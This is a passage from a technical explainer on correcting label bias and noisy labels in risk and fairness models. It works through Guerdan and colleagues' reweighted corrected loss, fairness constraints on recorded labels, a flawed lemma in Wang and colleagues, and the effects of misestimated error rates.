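Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed medical costs and found that error rates differed widely between enrolled and unenrolled patients. They divided patients at the 55th percentile of both cost and number of active chronic conditions. The table also gives the rates for all patients, which an analyst who ignored enrolment would use.

| Patients | Number | False positive rate of cost (α) | False negative rate of cost (β) | 1 − α − β |
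|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Applying the error rates for all patients to the enrolled ones would produce probabilities above 100%. If the enrolled rates are constant, every enrolled patient has at least a 64% chance of high recorded costs. For a patient at 64%, correcting with the overall rates gives a true chance of (0.64 − 0.37)/0.25 = 1.08, or 108%, while correcting with the enrolled rates gives 0.

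Guerdan and colleagues copied the data again to check whether the synthetic copying had created the difference, and found almost the same rates, 0.65 and 0.14 for enrolled patients. They could not retrain the risk model because the public data omit the necessary features. The finding does not overturn the original audit, because Obermeyer and colleagues had looked for racial differences in the programme's effects and found none.

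#### The reweighted corrected loss

Separate error rates solve only part of the problem. To predict risk under enrolment, an analyst has to train on people who enrolled, and they may differ from everyone else. Guerdan and colleagues combine the corrected loss with weights that make the enrolled people resemble the whole population:

1. Split the data into three parts.
2. On one part, estimate the error rates among people who received the decision of interest, using anchors.
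3. On another, train a model to predict each person's chance of receiving that decision from their features.
4. On the remaining part, keep only the people who received the decision. Give each a weight equal to the overall share who received it, divided by that person's own chance of receiving it.
5. Train the risk model on these people, multiplying each person's corrected loss by their weight.

Suppose a population of 1,000 is half mild cases and half severe ones, and doctors enrol 100 of the mild cases and 400 of the severe ones, or 50% of the population overall. Each mild case had a 20% chance of enrolment and gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, while each severe case had an 80% chance and gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The enrolled cases of each type then have a total weight of 250, which restores the equal split in the population.

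Guerdan and colleagues prove that the weighted corrected loss equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the true outcomes that everyone would have had under the chosen decision. The proof needs constant error rates for each decision and true outcome, as well as three causal assumptions:

- *Consistency*: the outcome and record in the data are the ones that belong to the decision the person actually received.
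- *Ignorability*: among people with the same features, the decision is unrelated to their possible outcomes and records. This fails if doctors enrol patients who look frail in ways that the data do not show.
- *Positivity*: everyone has some chance of receiving each decision. Otherwise the data contain nobody from whom to learn about certain people.

Guerdan and colleagues consider ignorability the most demanding of these. Even when positivity holds, low enrolment probabilities can cause difficulty. In the cost data, only 0.9% of patients enrolled, so an enrolled patient who had a 1 in 1,000 chance of enrolment would count about nine times. The corrected loss would then magnify the effect of this person's label several times more. If label bias also differed between groups, groups A and B would each need their own error rates for each decision, and half of those rates would have to be estimated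 from the 452 enrolled patients.

A simulation with known outcomes shows what each part of the correction contributes. The models predicted outcomes without treatment from 60,000 simulated cases, and the corrected losses used the true error rates. The table gives the models' accuracy for three pairs of α₀ and β₀.

| Training | α₀ = 0, β₀ = 0.4 | α₀ = 0.2, β₀ = 0.2 | α₀ = 0.4, β₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
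| True outcomes, ignoring treatment | 61.6% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Recorded outcomes of untreated people | 51.4% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| Corrected loss, untreated people | 67.1% | 67.8% | 68.6% |
| Reweighted corrected loss, untreated people | 73.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| True outcomes without treatment, everyone | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.9% |

A model that ignored treatment predicted poorly even when trained on true outcomes, because it learned an average of two different risks. The reweighted corrected loss came within about five points of the best possible training in all three columns. When the error rates were equal, however, the uncorrected model for untreated people did even better. Equal error rates do not move the threshold, so the correction adds variance without improving the decisions.

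Reweighting helped less on real data. Guerdan and colleagues added label errors and uneven selection to the Oregon health insurance data and data from a job-training trial, then used each model to estimate the average effect of treatment. With the true error rates, training with the corrected loss worked about as well as training on the unaltered outcomes, with or without reweighting. They suggest that their networks were flexible enough to learn the risks without the weights.

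## Correcting fairness constraints as well as the loss

A corrected loss makes a model fit the true labels on average, but the model may still find a larger share of the positives in one group than in the other. An organisation that wants to prevent this can add a fairness constraint. For equal opportunity, training then looks for the model with the lowest loss among those that satisfy

|T_A − T_B| ≤ τ.

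Here T_A and T_B are the model's true positive rates in the two groups, and τ is the tolerance, the largest gap the organisation will accept. Equalized odds adds the same condition for the false positive rates, F_A and F_B.

Training software often enforces a fairness constraint by repeatedly reweighting the training examples until the gap between groups is within the tolerance, as Jiang and Nachum's algorithm does. Measuring the gap requires labels, and if the software uses the recorded labels, it may miss a real gap or try to remove one that does not exist.

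### Converting recorded error rates into true ones

For one group, T and F are the model's true and false positive rates measured against the true labels, and T_rec and F_rec are the same rates measured against the recorded labels. a is the share of recorded positives that are truly negative, and b is the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive.

Under group-dependent error, chance alone decides which of a group's true positives go unrecorded. A model that sees only the features therefore selects recorded and unrecorded true positives at the same rate, T. In the same way, it selects all true negatives at the rate F, whatever their recorded label. Each recorded class is a mixture of the two, so

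T_rec = (1 − a) T + a F

F_rec = b T + (1 − b) F.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives this conversion for several kinds of bias, and Menon and colleagues give the conversion and its inverse.

As in the comparison of two towns, these shares depend on the base rate as well as on the error rates α and β. With π for the base rate and ρ for the recorded rate,

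a = α(1 − π)/ρ and b = βπ/(1 − ρ).

In group B, a is 0 and b is 15%.

Solving the two equations for T and F gives

T = T_rec + (T_rec − F_rec) × α(1 − ρ)/(ρ − α)

F = F_rec − (T_rec − F_rec) × βρ/(1 − ρ − β).

The base rate no longer appears because α, β and ρ together determine it. Each correction requires only one of the two noise rates, α for the true positive rate and β for the false positive rate. The earlier model, which selects 80% of the truly positive cases and 10% of the truly negative ones, has a recorded true positive rate of 80% and a recorded false positive rate of 20.2% in B. With α = 0, the true positive rate needs no correction. The multiplier for the false positive rate is 0.4 × 0.18/0.42 = 0.171, which gives 20.2% − 0.171 × 59.8% = 10%.

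### How a constraint on recorded labels does harm

Wang and colleagues prove that a constraint on recorded labels can make a model useless. They consider two groups that are identical except for their labels. Group A's are all correct, while in group B the same share of each true class has the wrong label. One rule applies to everyone, so T and F are the same in both groups. If the recorded true positive rates must be equal, then

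T = (1 − a) T + a F, which means a(T − F) = 0.

Since B's recorded positives include some true negatives, a is above 0, so T must equal F. The model then selects true positives and true negatives at the same rate in both A and B.

A model that can treat the groups differently avoids this outcome, but the constraint may still harm the group with correct labels. Suppose each group has 250 people with a 90% true chance of being positive and 750 with a 10% chance, which gives the usual 300 positives. The best classifier selects the 250 higher-chance people in each group and finds 75% of the true positives. Now suppose 30% of B's labels are wrong in each direction. B then has 420 recorded positives, half of them truly negative, and the best classifier's recorded true positive rate in B is only 39%. Selecting only 131 of the 250 higher-chance people in A equalises the recorded rates and adds the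 fewest errors. The actual true positive rates are then 39% in A and 75% in B.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect on the Adult income data. They flipped 30% of women's training labels in each direction and left men's labels correct. They then trained one model without a constraint and one constrained to have equal true positive rates.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
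|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.12% | 96.44% | 92.40% | 98.26% |
| False positive rate | 53.35% | 78.11% | 46.81% | 84.32% |
| Accuracy | 91.62% | 88.32% | 80.39% | 72.97% |

The constraint reduced the model's accuracy for both groups, and the drop was larger for men, although their labels were correct. The constrained model selected nearly all true positives but also most true negatives, which resembles the outcome in the theorem.

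However, the theorem explains little of this result. The figures imply that 89% of women and 69% of men are positive, so "positive" must mean the lower income here. Because few women are truly negative, only about 5% of the women recorded as positive would be truly negative. According to the conversion, the true positive rate on the recorded labels rose from about 94.9% without the constraint to 95.5% with it for women, and from 92.4% to 98.3% for men. On these labels, which the constraint used, women's rate was therefore 2.5 points higher than men's without the constraint and 2.7 points lower with it. A much smaller change to the model would have closed the gap, so the training procedure may be partly responsible. In another test with the same flips, Wang and colleagues required equalized odds instead, and overall accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 83.8% with clean labels.

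### How a constraint can recover the best classifier

*Recovering from Biased Data* shows that applying a fairness constraint to the recorded labels can also help, and that this doesn't require estimating the error rates. Under certain conditions, the most accurate classifier on the recorded labels that satisfies equal opportunity is also the most accurate one on the true labels.

The same two groups each have 250 higher-chance and 750 lower-chance people, but this time B's records miss 60% of its true positives at random and contain no false positives. Only 90 of B's 250 higher-chance people are recorded as positive, so a model trained without a fairness constraint rejects everyone in B.

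| People selected | Mistakes on recorded labels | Recorded true positive rates, A and B | Mistakes on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 higher-chance people in A, nobody in B | 220 | 75% and 0% | 400 |
| 250 higher-chance people in each group | 290 | 75% and 75% | 200 |
| Nobody | 420 | 0% and 0% | 600 |

The constraint rules out the classifier in the top row. A model could still reject everyone in B, but only by rejecting everyone in A too, which causes many mistakes on A's correct labels. The best remaining option is the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the true labels.

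The proof relies on several conditions:

- A's labels are correct. B's errors are random and one-sided, so some true positives are recorded as negative but no true negatives are recorded as positive.
- Everyone's true chance is either 1 − η or η, where η is below 50% and the same in both groups. The same share of each group has the higher chance, so the base rates are equal and the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity.
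- The model can use a different rule for each group, and there is unlimited data.
- The errors in B do not outweigh the evidence from A. If r is B's share of the data, this means 2rβ(1 − η) < 1 − 2η.

The paper's inequalities also cover people missing from the data, and reduce to the one above when nobody is missing. In the example, r is 0.5 and η is 0.1, so the constraint works until the records miss 89% of B's positives. If B makes up no more than a third of the data and η is below 0.25, the constraint works for any β below 1.

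Sharma and Deshpande prove that the inequality is necessary as well as sufficient. They also relax the assumption of two true chances, letting individual chances vary as long as they all stay at least a fixed distance from 50% and the base rates are still equal. For any other population, they consider a classifier that can decline to decide uncertain cases. If the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity and the same inequalities hold, training with the constraint reproduces the decisions that classifier makes.

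Demographic parity also works in the example. *Recovering from Biased Data* lists it as inadequate for label bias, but changing labels does not change how many people a classifier selects. Sharma and Deshpande derive a separate condition for demographic parity, which reduces to the same inequality when nobody is missing from the data.

#### Why the two results do not conflict

The main difference is whether the records contain false positives. If they do not, a is 0 and the recorded true positive rate equals the true one. A classifier then satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels exactly when it does so on the true labels. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, B's recorded positives include true negatives, so the constraint compares different kinds of people in A and B. (Wang and colleagues describe the earlier result as one about errors that are the same in every group, but in fact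 only B's labels have errors.)

Whether the constraint improves accuracy also depends on the true labels. If the most accurate classifier has unequal true positive rates, even a correctly measured constraint excludes it. The organisation may still want the constraint for fairness, but it will lose some accuracy.

The errors must also be random. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) considers an adversary who chooses how to corrupt part of the data. Under an equal opportunity constraint, the unavoidable error can grow with the square root of the fraction corrupted, so even a small amount of corruption can add considerable error.

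### An error in a published correction

Wang and colleagues propose correcting the constraint as well as the loss, but their conversion is wrong. Their Lemma 1 states, in the notation used here, that

T = (1 − β) T_rec + β F_rec

F = α T_rec + (1 − α) F_rec.

Suppose, for example, that 500 of 1,000 people are truly positive, the records miss 40% of them at random, and no negatives are recorded as positive. A perfect classifier selects all 300 recorded positives and the 200 true positives among the 700 recorded negatives, so T_rec is 1 and F_rec is 0.286. The lemma gives a true positive rate of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.286 = 0.714, when the correct value is 1, and a false positive rate of 0.286, when the correct value is 0.

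The proof correctly divides the true positives into those recorded as positive and those recorded as negative. It then assumes that the model selects these missed positives at the same rate as all other recorded negatives. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on recorded labels has no other information about the true ones. But the model predicts from features, which are related to the true label. In the example, it selects all 200 missed positives and none of the 500 true negatives, although all 700 are recorded as negative.

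The assumption also contradicts the error model. Under group-dependent error, the prediction is independent of the recorded label given the true label, but the lemma requires it to be independent of the true label given the recorded label. If the labels contain errors, both can hold only when T equals F, meaning the model cannot distinguish positives from negatives.

Wang and colleagues present the lemma as an extension of a result by Menon and colleagues. That result is correct, but its α and β are the shares called a and b here. The lemma resembles Menon and colleagues' formula for recorded rates, except that the true and recorded rates are swapped and the label error rates replace the shares.

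#### Which of the results survive

| Result in Wang and colleagues | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| With one clean group and one with equal errors in both directions, a constraint on recorded labels makes a shared rule useless | Yes. The proof uses the faulty step, but the correct conversion leads to the same conclusion |
| If error rates are the same in every group, equalized odds on recorded labels ensures equal true positive rates on true labels | Only if base rates are also equal |
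| If error rates differ, a formula gives the size of the true gaps | No |
| Corrected constraints for the corrected loss and for peer loss | No |
| The corrected loss and the group-weighted peer loss | Yes. Neither depends on the lemma |

To illustrate the result about equal error rates, suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0 in two groups with base rates of 50% and 20%. If a model has a recorded true positive rate of 60% and a recorded false positive rate of 10% in both groups, its actual true positive rate is 70% in the group with the higher base rate and 100% in the other.

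The formula for the true gaps can even find a gap in the wrong error rate. In the running example, suppose a model has a recorded true positive rate of 80% and a recorded false positive rate of 20% in both A and B. The formula gives a gap of 24 points in the true positive rates and none in the false positive rates. The actual true positive rates are equal, while the actual false positive rates are 20% in A and about 10% in B. A model can still satisfy equalized odds on recorded labels and have a real gap, so the general warning holds.

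The faulty constraint can be worse than an uncorrected one. If a model selects 80% of actual positives and 10% of actual negatives in both groups, the recorded true positive rates are also 80% in both. The lemma would change B's rate to 56%, and training would then try to close a 24-point gap that does not exist. The lemma appears to have no published correction.

#### Why the experiments still look good

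Wang and colleagues still found improvements in their experiments. They flipped training labels at rates that differed by group, required equalized odds, and tested the models on clean labels. The table gives the results obtained using the true label error rates. Each cell shows the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, followed by accuracy.

| Dataset | Clean labels | No correction | Corrected loss and constraint | Peer loss and constraint |
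|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 groups | 0.5%, 83.8% | 8.4%, 76.1% | 1.5%, 81.2% | 1.2%, 77.0% |
| COMPAS arrests, 2 groups | 2.3%, 65.2% | 3.0%, 60.7% | 0.5%, 61.7% | 1.8%, 63.8% |
| COMPAS arrests, 4 groups | 5.9%, 66.0% | 12.9%, 53.7% | 0.9%, 65.7% | 1.4%, 60.3% |
| COMPAS violent crime, 4 groups | 0.4%, 60.2% | 7.2%, 52.2% | 4.8%, 53.1% | 2.1%, 55.6% |
| German credit, 2 groups | 0.7%, 74.5% | 2.7%, 70.5% | 11.8%, 68.5% | 0.0%, 70.0% |
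| Law school, 2 groups | 0.6%, 90.7% | 2.7%, 90.2% | 0.4%, 90.3% | 0.0%, 90.3% |

The gap was narrower than with no correction in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and accuracy was higher in 10. The corrected losses are valid and may account for much of the improvement. Wang and colleagues did not test them with an uncorrected constraint, so the results don't show whether the faulty constraint helped or hurt.

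A model that makes the same prediction for nearly everyone can also have a small gap, because it roughly satisfies equalized odds on any labels, including faulty ones. This may have happened with peer loss on the German data, where the gap was zero and accuracy was 70.0%. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good credit risks, so a model that approved everyone would be about as accurate.

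### The corrected problem

The correct version is to minimise the average corrected loss over the recorded labels, subject to

|T_A − T_B| ≤ τ

and, for equalized odds, |F_A − F_B| ≤ τ as well. The software calculates T and F for each group from its recorded rates, using the two formulas derived from the conversion and the group's own α, β and ρ. For the running example, equal opportunity needs no correction because α is 0 in both groups. For equalized odds, the software has to subtract 0.171 × (T_rec − F_rec) from B's recorded false positive rate.

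The analyst needs α and β for each group, which the corrected loss already requires, and can get everything else from the data. An analyst who wants only equal opportunity doesn't need β for the constraint but still needs it for the loss. When α is close to ρ, most recorded positives are false and the formula for T divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the estimates have large effects on T.

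The software should measure the recorded rates on people the model was not trained on. On its training data, a model that has memorised wrong labels would select recorded positives more often than missed positives, and the conversion would no longer hold.

Adjusting a fairness constraint's tolerance can correct for wrongly recorded group membership, but it is not enough to correct for wrong outcome labels. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) study data in which some people's recorded group is wrong, for example because survey respondents hid it. If 10% of each recorded group belongs to the other group, a true gap of 10 points in selection rates appears as 8. An analyst who wants a true gap of no more than 5 points can therefore set the tolerance to 4. Wrong outcome labels mix true and false positive rates in proportions that can differ between groups,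 so even a tolerance of zero, which makes the recorded rates equal, can leave the true rates unequal.

The conversion also fails if errors depend on the case. In the earlier example where the 120 unrecorded positives in B seldom see a doctor, the recorded true positive rate is 80% and α is 0, so the formula gives 80%, but the actual rate is 52%. An analyst who doesn't know how the errors relate to the model's predictions can only give a range for the actual rate.

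## What happens to the corrected model when the estimates are wrong

The corrected loss and constraints use α and β as if they were known, but an analyst usually has only estimates. A gold-standard sample of 100 people from group B could easily give an estimate of 0.3 or 0.5 when the true β is 0.4. Whether the correction still helps depends on the size and direction of the error, and on how much information the labels contain.

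### How far off an estimate of β can be

If no true negatives are recorded as positive, the analyst divides each recorded chance by 1 − β̂, where β̂ is the estimate of β. The corrected chance is then

p(x) × (1 − β) / (1 − β̂).

If β̂ is too low, the corrected chance is also too low, but it is still closer to the truth than the recorded chance. Any underestimate above zero therefore improves on no correction. An overestimate makes the corrected chance too high, and eventually the cure is as bad as the disease. The recorded chance is too low by the fraction β, and the corrected chance is too high by the same fraction when

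β̂ = 2β / (1 + β).

For group B this limit is 0.8/1.4 = 0.571. The estimated base rate is then 0.18/0.429 = 42%, which is as far above the true 30% as the recorded 18% is below it.

The limit is different if the analyst only needs yes-or-no decisions. An analyst who selects everyone whose corrected chance exceeds 50% is selecting everyone whose true chance exceeds 50% × (1 − β̂)/(1 − β). The table shows this cut-off for β = 0.4. The last column gives the number of extra mistakes, compared with using the correct cut-off, in a group whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

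| Estimate of β | Estimated base rate in B | Actual cut-off on the true chance | Extra mistakes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 18% | 83% | 111 |
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 67% | 28 |
| 0.3 | 25.7% | 58% | 7 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 42% | 7 |
| 0.571 | 42% | 36% | 20 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 25% | 63 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 17% | 111 |

Here the corrected model loses its advantage over the uncorrected one only when β̂ reaches 2β, or 0.8. Small errors in β̂ do little harm because they change decisions only for people with a true chance near 50%, for whom either decision is wrong about half the time.

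*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern. Its method lets an analyst write assumptions about the bias as a short program in a probabilistic logic language. During training, the program converts the model's predictions of the true label into predictions of the recorded one, much as the forward correction does. An experiment used simulated data with a bias probability of 0.3 and varied the probability assumed in the program. Accuracy on the true labels was highest when the assumed probability was 0.3 and fell only slightly for nearby values.

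The running example, however, leaves unusually large room for overestimating β. The gap between β and the base-rate limit is largest, at 0.17, when β is about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the limit is 0.18, so correcting with an estimate of 0.2 is worse than not correcting. If β is 0, any estimate above 0 does harm.

Wrong estimates can still give a correct comparison between groups if they err in the same way for each group. In the earlier example where nobody's true chance exceeded 85%, taking one minus the highest score as β gave 353 true positives in both A and B. Both figures are too high, but they correctly show the groups as equal. If the highest true chance were 95% in A and 75% in B, the same procedure would give 316 in A and 400 in B, creating a false gap in B's favour. Correcting only B can also create a false gap, even with the original 85%, because B would have 353 estimated positives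 while A would keep its recorded 300.

### When the records contain both kinds of error

With false records as well as missed positives, the corrected chance differs from the true chance by

[p(β̂ − β) − (1 − p)(α̂ − α)] / (1 − α̂ − β̂).

This expression shows that errors in α̂ matter more when positives are rare. At a base rate of 30%, an error in α̂ shifts the estimated base rate 2.3 times as much as an equal error in β̂, and at a base rate of 3%, 32 times as much. The divisor also magnifies errors in both estimates when the labels contain little information.

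The table shows the case where the base rate is 30%, the estimate of α is 0.05 too low and the estimate of β is 0.05 too high. In this case, both errors shift the results in the same direction.

| True α | True β | 1 − α − β | Recorded rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 34% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 26% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 33% | 80% |

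The recorded rate is closer to the truth than the corrected rate in every row, because false positives partly offset missed positives in the total. For individuals, either the record or the correction can be closer. In the row with α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, a person with a true chance of 90% has a recorded chance of 55% and a corrected chance of 100%, so the record is off by 35 points and the correction by 10. For a person with a true chance of 10%, the correction is again off by 10 points, but the record is off by only 5.

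Values close to 0.2 occur in practice. When Guerdan and colleagues compared medical costs with chronic conditions, 1 − α − β was 0.25 for all patients together. Mistakes of 0.05 in the same directions would raise every patient's corrected chance by 20 percentage points.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from wrong estimates. Let τ be the largest error in any of the estimated rates, or in the weights that the corrected loss calculates from them. The model trained with the estimates then has an average loss at most

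4τ × (the largest possible loss for one person)

above that of the model trained with the true rates. Both losses are measured on the training data with the correct weights. The proof is short. Each person's corrected loss contains two weights, so errors of up to τ in each can change a model's average loss by at most 2τ times the largest loss. This can make the wrong model look that much better than it is and the right model look that much worse, which gives 4τ.

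The limit is too loose to be useful in group B. If β̂ is 0.5 instead of 0.4, a recorded positive counts as 2 positives and −1 negative, instead of 1.67 and −0.67. That makes τ 0.33 and the limit 1.33, although no classifier can make more than one mistake per person. To guarantee at most 10 extra mistakes per 100 people, β̂ would have to be within about 0.01 of the truth. Log loss has no maximum, so the limit does not apply to it unless the analyst keeps predictions away from 0 and 100%.

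Wang and colleagues also state that enough data can make τ arbitrarily small. This is true only if the estimated rates converge on the true rates. Confident learning, the estimation method they use, can converge on the wrong rates when many cases are hard to predict, no matter how large the sample is.

A separate question is how quickly the estimates themselves improve with data. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) derive limits for this in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*. For the method that relies on the single most extreme score, the limit has three parts:

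- the distance between the highest true chance and 1, which more data cannot reduce
- the error from choosing the wrong person as the most extreme case
- the error in that person's estimated recorded chance.

The last two shrink slowly when there are many features. With ten features and a recorded chance that varies fairly smoothly, halving the error in one person's estimated chance can take about 4,000 times as much data. The limit is again loose. If the highest true chance in group B is 85%, the limit on the error in β̂ is 0.5 even with unlimited data, while the actual error is 0.09.

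De Juan and colleagues propose using a set of high-scoring people instead of one person. For the missed-positive rate, the procedure is:

1. Train a model on half the data to score how likely each person is to have a positive record.
2. In the other half, consider sets made up of everyone above a given score, and keep only the sets that contain at least a chosen number of people.
3. Pick the set with the highest share of recorded positives. One minus that share is the estimate of β.

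The random part of the error then halves with every fourfold increase in data, whatever the number of features. On images of letters and handwritten digits, the new method's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the single-score method's error levelled off. But the correct label is clear for most such images. When the true labels of even the highest-scoring people are uncertain, the new method also overestimates β. Requiring a larger set makes this worse because it adds people whose labels are less certain.

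#### Errors in other weights

Some corrections also need weights that make a sample resemble the population, such as those Guerdan and colleagues use for patients enrolled in a care programme. Each person's weight is proportional to one divided by their chance of being in the sample. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) gives an upper bound on how much mistakes in these weights can change the model's error. The bound grows with the square of the largest weight.

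The square arises because each weight is one divided by the estimated chance. If a person's chance is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.75, the weight rises from 1.25 to 1.33. If the chance is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, the same error of 0.05 doubles the weight from 10 to 20. The corrected loss behaves similarly because it divides by 1 − α − β, but the proof does not apply to it because it also has negative weights. The proof covers models trained with a penalty on complexity, and a stronger penalty makes them less sensitive to the weights.

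Cortes and colleagues drew biased samples from nine datasets and tested two ways of estimating the weights. Weights estimated from clusters of similar cases reduced the prediction error on all nine. Kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the sample's average features match the population's, did worse than no weights on four. On California house prices, the error was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with the true weights, 0.375 with the cluster weights and 0.595 with kernel mean matching, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1. The researchers chose samples for which the true weights helped most, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

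### When the error model is wrong

All these limits on label correction assume that error rates are constant within each group and that only their values are uncertain. If the rates vary with a person's features, no single pair of rates is correct for the whole group, and even a correction that uses the exact average rates can be misleading.

Suppose 500 people in group B see a doctor regularly and have a 36% chance of being truly positive, while the other 500 seldom see one and have a 24% chance. The records include all 180 positives among the regular patients and none of the 120 among the others. The average β, the share of positives missing from the records, is therefore 0.4, and an analyst who knows this divides each person's chance of being recorded as positive by 0.6.

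| | True chance | Recorded chance | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patients | 36% | 36% | 60% |
| People who seldom see a doctor | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| All of group B | 30% | 18% | 30% |

The correction gets the group's base rate exactly right, but it does nothing for the people whose illness went unrecorded, and it makes the previously correct predictions for regular patients wrong. With a cut-off of 50%, a care programme would now admit all the regular patients and nobody else. Comparing the group's average prediction with a reliable survey would not reveal these errors.

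*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods that estimate error rates did much worse when errors depended on the image than when they were spread evenly over the classes. With evenly spread errors, one of these methods, VolMinNet, usually classified images more accurately when its estimated error rates were closer to the true ones. When more than half the labels were wrong, its estimates became much worse and its accuracy fell too.

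### Simulated outcomes with known and estimated rates

Guerdan and colleagues also ran their 60,000-case simulation with estimated rates, which shows how much estimating them reduces accuracy. The table compares a model trained on untreated people's uncorrected records with models trained with the reweighted corrected loss, using either the true rates or estimates based on the lowest and highest scores. It gives accuracy on the true outcomes, averaged over ten runs.

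| α and β without treatment | No label correction | Corrected, estimated rates | Corrected, true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.4 | 51.4% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 68.2% | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 75.1% | 66.6% | 72.5% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 67.8% | 68.4% | 74.3% |
| 0.4 and 0 | 61.9% | 64.6% | 75.0% |

Accuracy was about 5 to 10 points lower with estimated rates than with the true rates. With the estimates, the correction did worse than no correction in two of the five settings. Given the variation between runs, it clearly helped when all the errors were in one direction and clearly did harm when α and β were equal, where the 50% cut-off was already correct. The other two differences are too small to interpret.

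These conditions were favourable because there was only one feature and the simulated data contained cases with no risk and cases with certain risk, which made both anchors valid. The loss must therefore come from estimating scores and weights from a finite sample. Further runs used much smaller samples. Models that used the true rates came close to the best possible accuracy with 1,000 cases or more, while models that used estimated rates did poorly at every sample size. Guerdan and colleagues suspect that errors in the estimated rates carry over into the later steps.

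Mistakes can also cancel each other out. When α was 0 and β was 0.4, the model trained with the corrected loss but without the weights for treatment scored 72.4% with estimated rates and 67.1% with the true ones. The errors in the estimated rates may have offset the effect of the missing weights, but an analyst could not count on this.

### Health insurance and job training

Guerdan and colleagues also compared true with estimated rates in their tests on data from real people. The Oregon data covered 12,994 people in the health insurance lottery, with 58 features each. The job-training data combined 297 people who had received training with 2,915 who had not, and 15% of the combined group were unemployed at the end. The researchers flipped outcomes only for people who had received no insurance offer or job training. The models had to estimate the effect of treatment, which was actually an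 increase of 1.5 percentage points in diagnoses in Oregon and a decrease of 7.7 points in unemployment in the job-training data.

The corrected models did well with the true error rates, but with estimated rates their results depended heavily on the choice of anchors. The no-risk anchor combined with the true base rate worked well. Both combinations with the certain-risk anchor gave larger errors and varied more between runs.

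In Oregon, the highest true chance was about 0.85 without the insurance offer and 0.81 with it. Suppose the offer had no effect and 30% of people in each condition received a diagnosis. If the analyst assumed that the highest chance was 1, the corrected rates would be 0.30/0.85 = 35.3% without the offer and 0.30/0.81 = 37.0% with it. The offer would appear to increase diagnoses by 1.7 percentage points, which is more than its actual effect in the experiment.

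When the certain-risk anchor is false, knowing the base rate makes the average correct, but the line between true and recorded chances still has the wrong slope. With a base rate of 30% and a highest true chance of 85%, the correction would turn 85% into 100% and 60% into 68%, and every true chance below about 6% would become negative. An analyst with a reliable base rate would do better to combine it with the no-risk anchor, which was nearly exact in Oregon.

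### Fairness corrections with estimated rates

Wang and colleagues also ran their equalized odds tests with error rates estimated by confident learning. As before, each cell of the table gives the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates, followed by accuracy. The corrected constraints in these tests use a faulty formula, so the results reflect the whole procedure, not just the corrected losses.

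| Dataset | No correction | Corrected loss, true rates | Corrected loss, estimated rates | Peer loss, true rates | Peer loss, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 groups | 8.4%, 76.1% | 1.5%, 81.2% | 1.4%, 76.0% | 1.2%, 77.0% | 1.7%, 75.1% |
| COMPAS arrests, 2 groups | 3.0%, 60.7% | 0.5%, 61.7% | 0.4%, 62.3% | 1.8%, 63.8% | 1.1%, 65.3% |
| COMPAS arrests, 4 groups | 12.9%, 53.7% | 0.9%, 65.7% | 2.5%, 58.8% | 1.4%, 60.3% | 1.4%, 57.6% |
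| COMPAS violent crime, 4 groups | 7.2%, 52.2% | 4.8%, 53.1% | 7.8%, 55.4% | 2.1%, 55.6% | 0.7%, 52.7% |
| German credit, 2 groups | 2.7%, 70.5% | 11.8%, 68.5% | 11.1%, 71.5% | 0.0%, 70.0% | 1.6%, 70.5% |
| Law school, 2 groups | 2.7%, 90.2% | 0.4%, 90.3% | 2.0%, 89.9% | 0.0%, 90.3% | 0.6%, 90.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the methods do similarly well with true and estimated rates, which is roughly right for the gaps but less convincing for accuracy. Correction narrowed the gap in 10 of 12 comparisons with estimated rates and in 11 with true rates. But using estimated rates removed all of the corrected loss's accuracy gain on Adult and more than half of it on COMPAS arrests with four groups. The accuracy of the corrected methods often varied by 3 to 5 points between runs, so some of the accuracy differences between true and estimated rates, including those that favour the estimated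 rates, may be due to chance. With estimated rates, peer loss kept the gap below 2% in every row, perhaps because it needs only the sum of α and β for each group.

#### The German credit failure

On the German data, the corrected loss widened the gap from 2.7% to more than 11% with both the true and the estimated rates, so bad estimates cannot explain the increase. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the small size of the dataset, which has 1,000 cases, 800 of them for training.

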